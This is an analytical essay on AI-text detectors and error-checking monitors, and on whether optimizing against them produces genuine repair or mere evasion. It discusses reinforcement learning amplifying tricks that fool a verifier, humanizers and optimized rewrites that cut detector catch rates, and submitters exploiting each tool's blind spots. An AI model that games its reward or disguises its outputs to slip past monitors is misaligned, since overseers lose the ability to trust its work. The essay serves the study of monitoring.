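# Detecting AI Origin and Detecting Errors: Which Monitors Hold Up When Optimized Against

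## Two questions a monitor can ask

A monitor is any procedure that examines an output, or the system that produced it, and either passes or flags it. Examples include the AI-text detectors that universities use, newsroom fact-checks, and the test suites that AI companies run on code from models in training. Some monitors check provenance, which means how an output came to exist, and in particular whether an AI produced it. Others look for a defect in the output itself, such as a false claim, a failing program or an invalid proof step. The two are easy to confuse because many people expect AI text to be bad. The difference matters most when somebody tries to get past the monitor, because they might succeed by fixing the problem or by removing only the evidence of it.

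In mid-2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. When asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. But Sweden had joined in 2024, and the alliance had 32 members. According to the study's companion catalogue of errors, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that had since gone out of date.

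A monitor can check whether an AI wrote a text or whether the text contains an error. Here, Copilot wrote the text and the number it copied from a CBC story is wrong, but neither fact implies the other. A person who copied the number from the same story would have made the same mistake, and Copilot could have been right with a newer source.

Text can be written by a human or an AI, and its content can be correct or faulty, which gives four combinations. Price (2025) relays a *NY Times* report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI-written article summaries that year. In one case, two of the combinations appeared on the same page. The human-written article was right about when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but the AI summary gave the wrong timing for a broader tariff action. The table shows what a monitor that made no mistakes would do with each combination.

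| Text | Provenance monitor | Defect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct (the Bloomberg article) | passes | passes |
| Human, faulty (a reporter's wrong date) | passes, blind to the fault | flags |
| AI, correct (a summary with the right date) | flags | passes, blind to the origin |
| AI, faulty (the summary Bloomberg corrected) | flags | flags |

In the bottom row both monitors flag the text, but for unrelated reasons. The provenance monitor would have flagged the summary even if the date had been right. Provenance can still be a rough guide to defects in settings where AI text is often bad. The broadcasters found a significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of more than 3,000 AI answers. Blocking every AI answer would have stopped all of those, but it would also have blocked the 55% without such an issue and caught none of the mistakes that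 reporters make.

Provenance is a fact about how a text was produced, and the text alone may not reveal it. If a person types "NATO has 30 members" and Copilot generates the same four words, nothing in the words can distinguish the two. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) formalizes this by letting Z be the complete history of a document and X the finished text. A label such as "AI" or "human" comes from a rule applied to the history, Y = g(Z), but a detector has access only to X. Unless someone kept a record during the writing, the detector has to guess Y from whatever traces the history left in the wording.

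A defect depends on the world or the task as well as the text, so a correct text can become wrong while its origin stays the same. "NATO has 30 members" was true in 2022 and false in 2025. DW, the German broadcaster, got answers that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

Whether an output counts as an error also depends on the standard used. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* judges accuracy against the known truth or against the source that an answer cites. Copilot's NATO answer matches the CBC story it cites but is inaccurate, so a fact-checker that compared it only with that story would find no error. A program is judged against its task, so code that sorts a list in ascending order is wrong if the task calls for descending order.

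### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it passes something it should flag, and a false alarm, when it flags something it should pass. Schnell works through a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI essays and passes 95% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from an AI, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and misses five, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. If half the essays came from an AI, 95% of its flags would be right. Anyone who bases an accusation on a flag therefore needs a good estimate of how common AI essays are among those checked.

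Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a case. Researchers often avoid that choice by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three AI texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one AI text and one human text, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A threshold of 0.5 gives one miss and one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.85 gives two misses and no false alarms. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how many human writers a given threshold will wrongly flag.

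The phrase "false positive" has different meanings in research on detectors and verifiers. In papers on AI-text detectors, "positive" normally means "AI", so a false positive is a false alarm, in which the detector flagged a human text. In papers on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct, "positive" normally means "correct", so a false positive is a miss, in which the verifier accepted a wrong answer.

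### What "AI-generated" can mean

Counting a monitor's errors requires deciding what it should flag, and people have not agreed on this for monitors that detect AI origin. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects published definitions. One covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", including a human essay whose commas an AI corrected. Another covers only cohesive, grammatical and pertinent content from a large language model (LLM), which excludes a garbled chatbot answer.

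Schnell adds harder cases, such as a writer who takes an outline from an AI and writes every sentence, or one who supplies the argument, gets a machine draft and rebuilds every paragraph. Schnell's own paper is one of these, since GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections.

One response is to use more than two labels. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four: human originals, sentence-by-sentence rewrites with minimal edits, freer rewrites of the whole text, and model-written continuations of a brief opening. The extra labels help distinguish how much AI was involved, but the simulated edits may not resemble what people do when they write with an AI.

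*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people write with AI. For its benchmark, AITDNA, 99 participants wrote short texts in an editor that logged every keystroke-level change, prompt and AI reply. They could ask a model to continue their text or revise a passage, and could reject what it offered. After filtering, 362 texts remained, about three quarters of them co-written. The logs show whether each token (a word or piece of a word) came from the human, the AI or a mixture of both, and which prompt led to it.

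With that record, the researchers could label the same texts under different meanings of "AI-generated". They identified seven such meanings and tested detectors on six. The table gives results for Pangram, a commercial detector, on the five that suit its output format. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positive cases caught.

| What counts as AI-generated | F1 | False-alarm rate |
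|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its tokens from an AI | 0.93 | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its tokens from an AI | 0.85 | 33.5% |
| Wording absent from a reference collection of human texts | 0.74 | 41.9% |
| An AI sentence that supplies a key idea or directly answers the prompt | 0.44 | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence that came from anything other than a request for polishing | 0.25 | 60.1% |

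The last two rows are the closest to what many university and conference policies address, and Pangram does worst on them. GPTZero, another commercial detector, shows the same pattern. This makes sense, since what the writer asked for is in the prompt, which the detector doesn't have access to. F1 also tends to fall when fewer sentences count as positive, so it is safer to compare rows by their false-alarm rates, which rise steadily down the table. The open detectors did poorly even on whole documents, and seven of the eight flagged at least 95% of the texts they should have passed.

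The "at least half" threshold is itself a choice. Dycke and colleagues found that two existing benchmarks, DetectRL and Mixset, in effect use a threshold of zero, because they label every document in the relevant sets as AI, including some with no AI tokens.

Several conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish a review but not to write it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and produced AI versions with varying degrees of human input. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews in the harder test set and flagged none of the human ones. But it returned "AI" for 3.1% of the human reviews that an LLM had only polished, and GPTZero did so for 3.4%. NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had polished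 with an LLM, a 3% rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations.

The two products also classified polished reviews differently. Pangram labeled 74.7% of them "Human", while GPTZero labeled only 10.5% that way. Of the full reviews that an LLM had expanded from a human reviewer's key points, Pangram labeled 92.6% "AI" and 5.8% "Mixed".

Whether a result counts as a failure sometimes depends on the definition of AI origin. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested a detector on 936 human drafts and 936 AI texts and got an AUROC of 0.935. An AI then edited the human drafts. For the most heavily edited versions, with 60–80% of the text changed, the AUROC fell to 0.777. The detector got worse at identifying who wrote the first draft. But if AI origin means that an AI supplied most of the words, many of the edited drafts arguably should be relabeled as AI.

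More AI involvement does not always make a text easier to classify, either. OpAI-Bench (2026) gradually revises human documents into AI text over nine successive versions, and the mixed versions in the middle were often harder to detect than those at either end. Professional editing also changes detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 pairs of academic texts before and after editing, and some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores while others gave them higher ones.

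### Who optimizes, and what they can change

All of these tests measured detectors on texts that nobody had tuned to beat them. Optimization pressure is systematic effort, by training or editing, to get a better verdict from a monitor. It can lead to repair, which removes what the monitor was meant to find, or to evasion, which leaves it in place but avoids detection. Three parties can apply this pressure.

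The provider, the company that builds and serves the model, has the most control. It chooses the training data and rewards, and it can change how the model picks each word, for instance to embed a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as its own. Its changes affect every later output. It often owns the monitor too, so it can fix weaknesses it notices.

Users work on one text at a time. They can reword the prompt, pick the best of several drafts, rewrite passages by hand, or run the text through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. They cannot change a closed model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they can often check their text against a detector as many times as they like. Not all of these users are cheating. Saha and colleagues consider a reviewer who has polished a draft within the rules and then humanizes it for fear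 of a false alarm.

The model in training differs from the others on this list because it need not have any goals. Training only changes how likely it is to produce each output, usually through reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a verifier or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. If a certain kind of wrong answer gets past the verifier, the algorithm reinforces it just as it would a right one. The verifier's failure is then an exploitable miss, meaning one that the monitored party can learn to trigger on purpose, although for a model "on purpose" may mean only that training has made the wrong answer likely.

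Developers often add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to their starting values. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a trick that fools the verifier appears in 1% of answers at the start and receives a reward of 1, while everything else receives 0. With β = 1, the trick ends up in 2.7% of answers. With β = 0.1, it ends up in 99.6%. The percentages would be the same if the rewarded 1% were honest solutions, because the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model.

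## Repair and evasion as responses to a monitor

Whether optimizing against a monitor leads to repair or evasion depends partly on what the monitor looks for. The xkcd web comic *Constructive* provides a useful thought experiment. Spammers' bots have learned to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, so one character has built a comment system in which users rate whether each other's comments are constructive. A friend asks what will happen when spammers train their bots to write constructive, helpful comments, which the builder would consider a complete success.

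A CAPTCHA is a provenance monitor, so a spammer who beats it can still post spam. A commenter on Outside the Beltway's *Constructive Blog Comments* pointed out that spammers paid people to solve the puzzles. The CAPTCHA then correctly detected a human, but the spam still got through. The comic's rating system is a defect monitor, and the only way past it is to write something helpful. In the hover text, the speaker starts to worry about people who can't join the community because they are bad at writing helpful comments, then breaks off on realizing that this is fine too.

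The argument behind the joke has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone optimizing against a monitor takes the cheapest route to a pass.
2. Editing a finished text cannot change where it came from, so getting an AI text past a provenance monitor by editing it is evasion.
3. Editing can remove an error, so getting a faulty text past a defect monitor may be repair.
4. Pressure on a defect monitor can therefore do useful work, while editing to satisfy a provenance monitor only makes AI text harder to recognize.

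*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI text about disasters, pairs texts with altered versions and treats both as having the same origin. A detector that measured only origin should therefore score them almost alike. But with one configuration of the detector Fast-DetectGPT, the average score of AI texts dropped from −3.45 to −3.93 after the alterations, which made them look less like AI text. The average for human texts rose slightly, from −3.79 to −3.74.

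*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports a much larger gap, produced deliberately. AI rewrites of scientific abstracts were optimized to evade particular detectors, and the share that Pangram caught fell from 96.0% to 27.0%. The rewrites generally kept the content, and all of them were still AI-generated.

### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when a classifier makes decisions about them. In the usual model, a Stackelberg game, a decision-maker commits to a classifier f and publishes it. A person with features x then chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the benefit of the new classification minus what the person gives up to make the change.

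Ren and colleagues point out that a user can keep editing a text until it passes a fixed detector, while retraining the detector is slow and takes newly labeled examples. They propose refitting the detector to each batch of submitted texts, so that it adapts after users have made their edits. The refitted detector caught 93.3% of the adversarial text. Refitting makes evasion harder, but it doesn't give the user any way to repair the origin of a finished text.

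*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that classical work in this field assumes that changing the features does not change the true label. This assumption fits a provenance monitor applied to a finished text very well, but it fits a bank assessing loan applicants less well. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of applicants who want to look more creditworthy. They can change how they spread their spending over several credit cards, which affects only how they look to the bank, or take a money-management course, which may make them better at repaying.

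*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming from improvement by their causal effects. Gaming changes the classifier's verdict Ŷ but not the true label Y, and improvement changes both. A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average of Y. Only changes to causal features, the ones that affect Y, can raise that average.

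It is often unclear which features are causal. Suppose a software company screens job applicants by their open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

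Miller and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable. Their proof assumes a procedure that takes data and a list of costs, and either returns a classifier that makes people improve or reports that none exists. Suppose the label is skill, and the listed costs let applicants change their contributions for free but make changing anything else cost more than a good verdict is worth. If the procedure returns a classifier, contributions must cause skill, because otherwise changing them could not raise it. If it reports that none exists, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables gives the direction of every causal link.

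Observational data cannot settle those causal directions in general, so designing good incentives requires causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always improve its effect. It shows that a correlation isn't enough to design good incentives, not that good incentives are impossible. If articles with broken links contain more false claims, a monitor that flags broken links may be quite accurate at first. Once writers learn about it, they will fix the links and leave the false claims in place.

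It would be natural to conclude that a monitor has to look at causes, but Miller and colleagues have a counterexample. To put it in terms of articles, let X be the research behind an article, Y its accuracy and Z the number of sources it cites. Accuracy is research plus random noise, Y = X + noise, and citations are accuracy plus more noise, Z = Y + noise. The classifier rewards only Z, and adding citations does nothing for accuracy. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

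½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The writer's best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. When C₁₂ = 0, the writer pads the list of sources and accuracy stays the same. But suppose research makes sources cheaper to add, so that C₁₂ = −0.5. The writer then does 0.5 units more research, and accuracy rises by 0.5, although the monitor never looked at either.

### Effort spent on repair or disguise

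Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked what an evaluator can achieve when it can observe only the results of an agent's effort. In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more observable features, each at its own rate, and the evaluator combines the features into a score. The full model allows for diminishing returns, which the following example leaves out.

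Suppose an agent can spend each hour either fixing errors or disguising them. An hour of repair adds 2 points to its score on a monitor and an hour of disguise adds 3, so the agent disguises the errors. The evaluator can add a second monitor that also gives 2 points for an hour of repair. Whether the agent then switches to repair depends on how the two monitors are weighted and how many points disguise earns on the second.

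| Set-up | Value of an hour of repair | Value of an hour of disguise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2 | 3 | disguise |
| Two monitors with equal weight, disguise works on the first only | 4 | 3 | repair |
| Same, but the first monitor counts three times as much | 8 | 9 | disguise |
| Two monitors with equal weight, one disguise works on both | 4 | 6 | disguise |

Repairing an error can be the better choice even though disguising it is faster against the first monitor, because removing the error helps against every monitor that looks for it. Adding a second monitor doesn't favor repair if the same disguise works on both. If the monitors check the provenance of a finished AI text, the agent has nothing to repair, so any effort it makes goes into disguise.

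In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both grades, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test grade and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework grade. Matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, so a teacher who weights the two grades properly can get the student to spend all the time studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of studying with 12 minutes left over, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks could make the student study at all. They prove that, in general, if an agent can replace an action with others that produce the same features for less effort, no such rule can get the agent to put effort into that action. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features makes it optimal for the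 agent to put all its effort there.

Another option is to make the test harder to pass. In a linear model that Ahmadi and colleagues analyze, suppose gaming is the easiest way to gain points, and nobody would put in enough effort to gain more than five. Raising the pass mark by five points then keeps out everyone who was unqualified to begin with. The classifier makes no mistakes, but nobody has improved, and qualified people near the old pass mark now have to game the test to pass. A reviewer who humanizes an honestly polished review for fear of a false alarm is in a similar position.

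Keeping the rule secret doesn't reliably help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can learn about the rule from its decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who are unsure how a classifier works and finds that they favor changing features they expect to matter a lot and are fairly sure about. Those may not be the features the evaluator wants them to change.

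Repeated checks might be more promising. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming does not, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behavior. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which models promotion and relegation over time, likewise shows that classifier design alone can encourage long-run improvement. However, the assumption that gaming does not carry over fits an AI model in training poorly. Once training has made a trick likely, the trick keeps working in later rounds with no extra effort until somebody fixes the monitor.

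### Objections to the premises

Reinforcement learning reinforces the passing answers that a model happens to produce, rather than searching for the easiest way to pass. Suppose a model starts out solving a task honestly in 4% of its answers and fooling the verifier in 1%, and both earn a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum is about 80% honest solutions and 20% tricks, which keeps the original four-to-one ratio. On a harder task, where honest solutions start at 0.01% and tricks still start at 1%, tricks would outnumber honest solutions a hundred to one. So an easy route for a model is one it already takes fairly often, and repair is hardest on the tasks it can barely do.

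The premise about removing errors implies only that a system *may* pass a defect monitor by repairing its output. Real defect monitors miss some defects, and exploiting those misses may be easier than fixing anything. The comic's filter has this problem too, because it relies on readers' ratings, and readers can rate only how helpful a comment looks to them. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure even when the explanations were wrong. Training bots on such ratings would teach them to write clearly but might not make them more accurate.

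Comment sections already get spam that sounds more like human conversation than older spam did but is no more useful. In *The Future of Comments Is Lies, I Guess* (2025), a blog moderator describes a machine-written comment on a technical report. The report's abstract named the fault investigators found, but the comment discussed a different one that the bot had made up. The moderator had to know the subject to see the mistake, and complains that each message now takes longer to check. When the blog shkspr.mobi showed examples of conversational spam in 2026, one reader thought most of it might have got past their spam filter, and another was reminded of the xkcd comic.

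More rigorous monitors also have blind spots. Ding and colleagues want AI-written reports of software vulnerabilities to go through a series of automated checks, including code analysis and test runs, before a person reads them. They expect most bad reports to fail at the first stage, but warn that a submitter who knows each tool's weaknesses could describe a nonexistent vulnerability that no single tool can refute. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where one disguise works on both monitors.

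Whether editing can change a text's origin depends on what "origin" means. If the rule is that no AI may have contributed, editing cannot change the origin, because it cannot remove an event from the document's history. Under a less strict rule, a text counts as AI-generated when at least half its tokens came from an AI. If a person replaces 600 tokens of a 1,000-token AI draft by hand, the text no longer meets that definition, and the person has arguably repaired it. The text is still AI-generated if the rule depends on who supplied the key ideas. A complete human rewrite can therefore change a text's origin under some definitions, but an AI humanizer cannot, because the words it substitutes also come from an AI.

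A user can also respond to a provenance monitor by writing the text personally, which is usually what the monitor's owner wants. The premise covers only finished texts, and this user changes how the text is produced in the first place. The same mechanism applied in the citation example, where the monitor measured only a consequence but the writer still found it worthwhile to change the cause.

Whether that happens depends on how much work each option takes and how bad the penalty is. Suppose a student could write an essay in six hours or humanize an AI draft in ten minutes. If the detector catches 27% of humanized drafts, the rate that Ren and colleagues measured for Pangram, honest writing is the better choice only if the student considers the penalty worse than about 22 hours of work. At a 93.3% detection rate, that threshold falls to a little over six hours. If the detector with the 27%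 rate also flagged 10% of honest essays, with the same penalty, the threshold would rise from 22 hours to 34, because honest writers would also risk being penalized.

A model in training cannot repair its output to satisfy a provenance monitor, since everything it produces comes from an AI. If its reward depends on passing the monitor, training can reinforce only evasion.

The remaining objection is that making a text look more human might also improve it. If a detector reacts to stock phrases that readers also dislike, a writer who removes them to avoid a flag makes the text better. In Miller and colleagues' sense, this is improvement if the label is readability, but still gaming if the label is origin. The benefit also depends on the detector reacting to a real flaw, which may not be the case with bug reports. Ding and colleagues point out that human security researchers write these reports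 to rigid templates, and that this regularity can make a detector flag them as AI. A researcher who abandoned the template to look more human would probably make the report harder to use. How often evasion helps or harms a text has to be measured.

### The costs that decide the outcome

Let V be the most effort that a pass is worth, R the effort needed to repair the output, and E the effort needed to find and use a miss. An optimizer that weighs these will repair if R is less than both E and V, and evade if E is less than both R and V. If R and E both exceed V, it will give up, which is a good result when the output would have been a false bug report. For a finished AI text under a strict definition of origin, repair is impossible (R is infinite), so the optimizer can only evade or give up.

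The owner of a defect monitor can influence how hard it is to repair a defect and how hard it is to evade the monitor, though not always separately. Telling a programmer exactly which test failed makes the bug easier to fix, but it also makes it easier to write code that passes only that test. Reducing the number of defects the monitor misses, or adding other monitors that catch them, makes evasion harder without making repair harder.

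A report that passes the monitor may still contain faults that the monitor cannot measure. Suppose it flags 100 faulty reports and the writers revise them until all 100 pass. The monitor gives the same result whether the writers corrected 90 and disguised 10 or did the reverse. Telling those cases apart takes a separate check that nobody was optimizing against. Some corrections are also better than others. Efthymiou and colleagues make this point about heart disease, where diet and medication both lower a patient's risk but a doctor may prefer the change in diet. Similarly, a writer can deal with a false claim by finding the right answer or by deleting the sentence, and the reader learns more from the right answer.

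When AI-written text evades a provenance detector, how much its origin still matters depends on why someone wanted to know it. A teacher who sets an essay to find out whether a student can write learns nothing from a humanized AI essay, even an excellent one. For vulnerability reports, Ding and colleagues argue that origin is the wrong target. An AI-assisted analysis that passes formal verification is useful, and a report with a human researcher's valid cryptographic signature can still describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

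## Recognising AI text by its statistics

Most AI-text detectors infer a text's origin from its wording in one of two ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable the text is. Others are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing.

### Scores from a model's own probabilities

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a finished text, a detector runs it through such a model and records the probability the model gave to each token in the text. AI text usually gets high probabilities, because a similar model produced it by picking likely tokens.

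Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the writer chooses two less expected words, so that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to 11.2. A perplexity detector flags a text as AI-generated if its perplexity is below some threshold. Saha and colleagues used an equivalent measure, the average log-probability, as their simplest baseline.

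But perplexity also depends on the subject. A person's routine cover letter can be very predictable, and a chatbot's answer to a bizarre request can be surprising. Later detectors therefore compare the text with what a model would probably produce in the same place.

DetectGPT rewords a passage slightly and measures how much its log-probability changes. Small changes to a model's own text tend to make it less likely, while changes to human text make little difference on average. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison with less computation. At each position, it keeps the preceding words and considers other tokens the model might have produced there. It then calculates the average log-probability of these alternatives and the standard deviation. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real text is above their average. If the alternatives average −330 with a standard deviation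 of 15, a text at −300 scores 2, which suggests AI, and a text at −345 scores −1.

Binoculars uses two related language models. It divides the text's average surprisal (the negative log-probability per token) under one model by an expected value, which is the average surprisal of the other model's predictions at the same positions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives the standard threshold as 0.85, and lower scores count as AI. An ordinary AI text might have a surprisal of 2.4 and an expected value of 3.0, for a score of 0.8. If an odd request raises the text's surprisal to 4, the expected value might rise to 5, and the score is still 0.8. A detector using perplexity alone would probably have missed the second text.

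These methods don't need labeled examples, but they need a scoring model that predicts text in roughly the same way as the model that wrote it. Even when the same model writes and scores the text, their performance can be mediocre. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tested four of these methods on short passages from Llama 2, using Llama 2 for scoring, and found AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.82.

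### Classifiers trained on labeled text

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, describe how to build a trained detector. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite them. To make a detector for one version, they started with RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on 3,164 human abstracts and that version's rewrite of each, adjusting its weights until it scored the rewrites higher than the human abstracts. Then they set the score threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human abstracts from papers not used in training.

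Such a classifier learns its own features, and it works very well on text from the model it was trained on. At the 1% threshold, the median detector caught 99.9% of new rewrites by the model version it was trained on. Four public detectors that had not been trained on these abstracts, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of each version's rewrites.

GPTZero and Pangram are commercial classifiers of this kind, trained on text from many models. According to Saha and colleagues, Pangram's training pairs human texts with closely matched AI texts, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on accidental differences in topic or length. It also uses negative mining, a search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI text, so that later training can focus on them.

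A trained classifier learns how particular models write, so it can fail when a new version writes differently. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a journal that, when a vendor releases a new version, has training data only from that vendor's earlier ones. For 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way, the detector still caught at least 85% of rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight Meta model. The vocabulary of these two versions also differed most from that of their predecessors. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

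There is no sign that OpenAI or Meta was trying to fool detectors here. Detectors can stop flagging a provider's text just because the provider changed how its model writes for unrelated reasons.

Covering all the versions at once involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors and counted an abstract as AI-written if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

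### A limit on every detector

Better engineering can fix some of these failures, but how well any detector can do on a given text is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a human writes it and the probability that the AI does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

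Suppose only three texts were possible. Humans write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the AI writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.3. A detector that flags the third text catches 50% of the AI's output and falsely flags 20% of the humans', a gap of 0.3. No detector can achieve a larger gap, because TV is the most by which any detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate.

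Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, which equals the area under a plot of the catch rate against the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of x, the catch rate is at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under that ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. The limit is stricter when false accusations must be rare. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector can catch at most 51% of AI texts if TV is 0.5, and 11% if TV is 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

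The formula holds for any detector and any two distributions. The claim that detection must get harder also assumes that better language models have a smaller total variation distance from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with a small simulation and with measurements on four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They couldn't compare probabilities for every possible text, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this measure, larger models were closer to the human web text.

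Grouping can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create them, so the true distances were at least as large as the measured ones and may not have shrunk in the same way. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate human text. Developers train today's chatbots further, to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and this can make their style less like ordinary human writing.

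Detectors can still recognize most unaltered AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked leading chatbots whether a human or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97%, with no false alarms (one of the study's twelve authors works for Pangram's maker). The catch rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV, so TV must be about 0.97 or higher for that collection of texts. Better models have also become better detectors. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

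### What more text can do

Detection can still work when the TV is small, if there is enough text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) considers a social media account with many posts, all from the same source. The limit of Sadasivan and colleagues still applies, but the TV is now measured between whole collections of human and AI posts, and it approaches 1 as the number of posts grows.

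Suppose AI and human posts differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase, which appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a single post gives almost no evidence of who wrote it. With 100 posts per account, a detector that flags accounts using the phrase in more than 50 posts catches about 82% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 13% of human ones. With 1,000 posts per account and a cutoff of 500, it catches more than 99.9% of AI accounts and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human ones.

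Chakraborty and colleagues show that the amount of text needed to detect AI writing grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the amount needed. Their basic result assumes independent samples, but they extend it to dependent ones, such as sentences on the same topic, which require more text because each adds less new information. Both versions assume an ideal detector that has the exact probabilities of a human and the AI writing any given text. No real detector has these probabilities, and a teacher with one essay can't collect many more samples. A detector also can't simply pool a set of posts if a person wrote half of them.

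In experiments with real classifiers, giving a simple one two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because if the scores followed bell curves and the passages were independent, the second passage would raise AUROC to only about 0.81. Something else in the setup probably helped. Paraphrasing the AI text cut detection performance by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to classify.

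### Training a model against a detector

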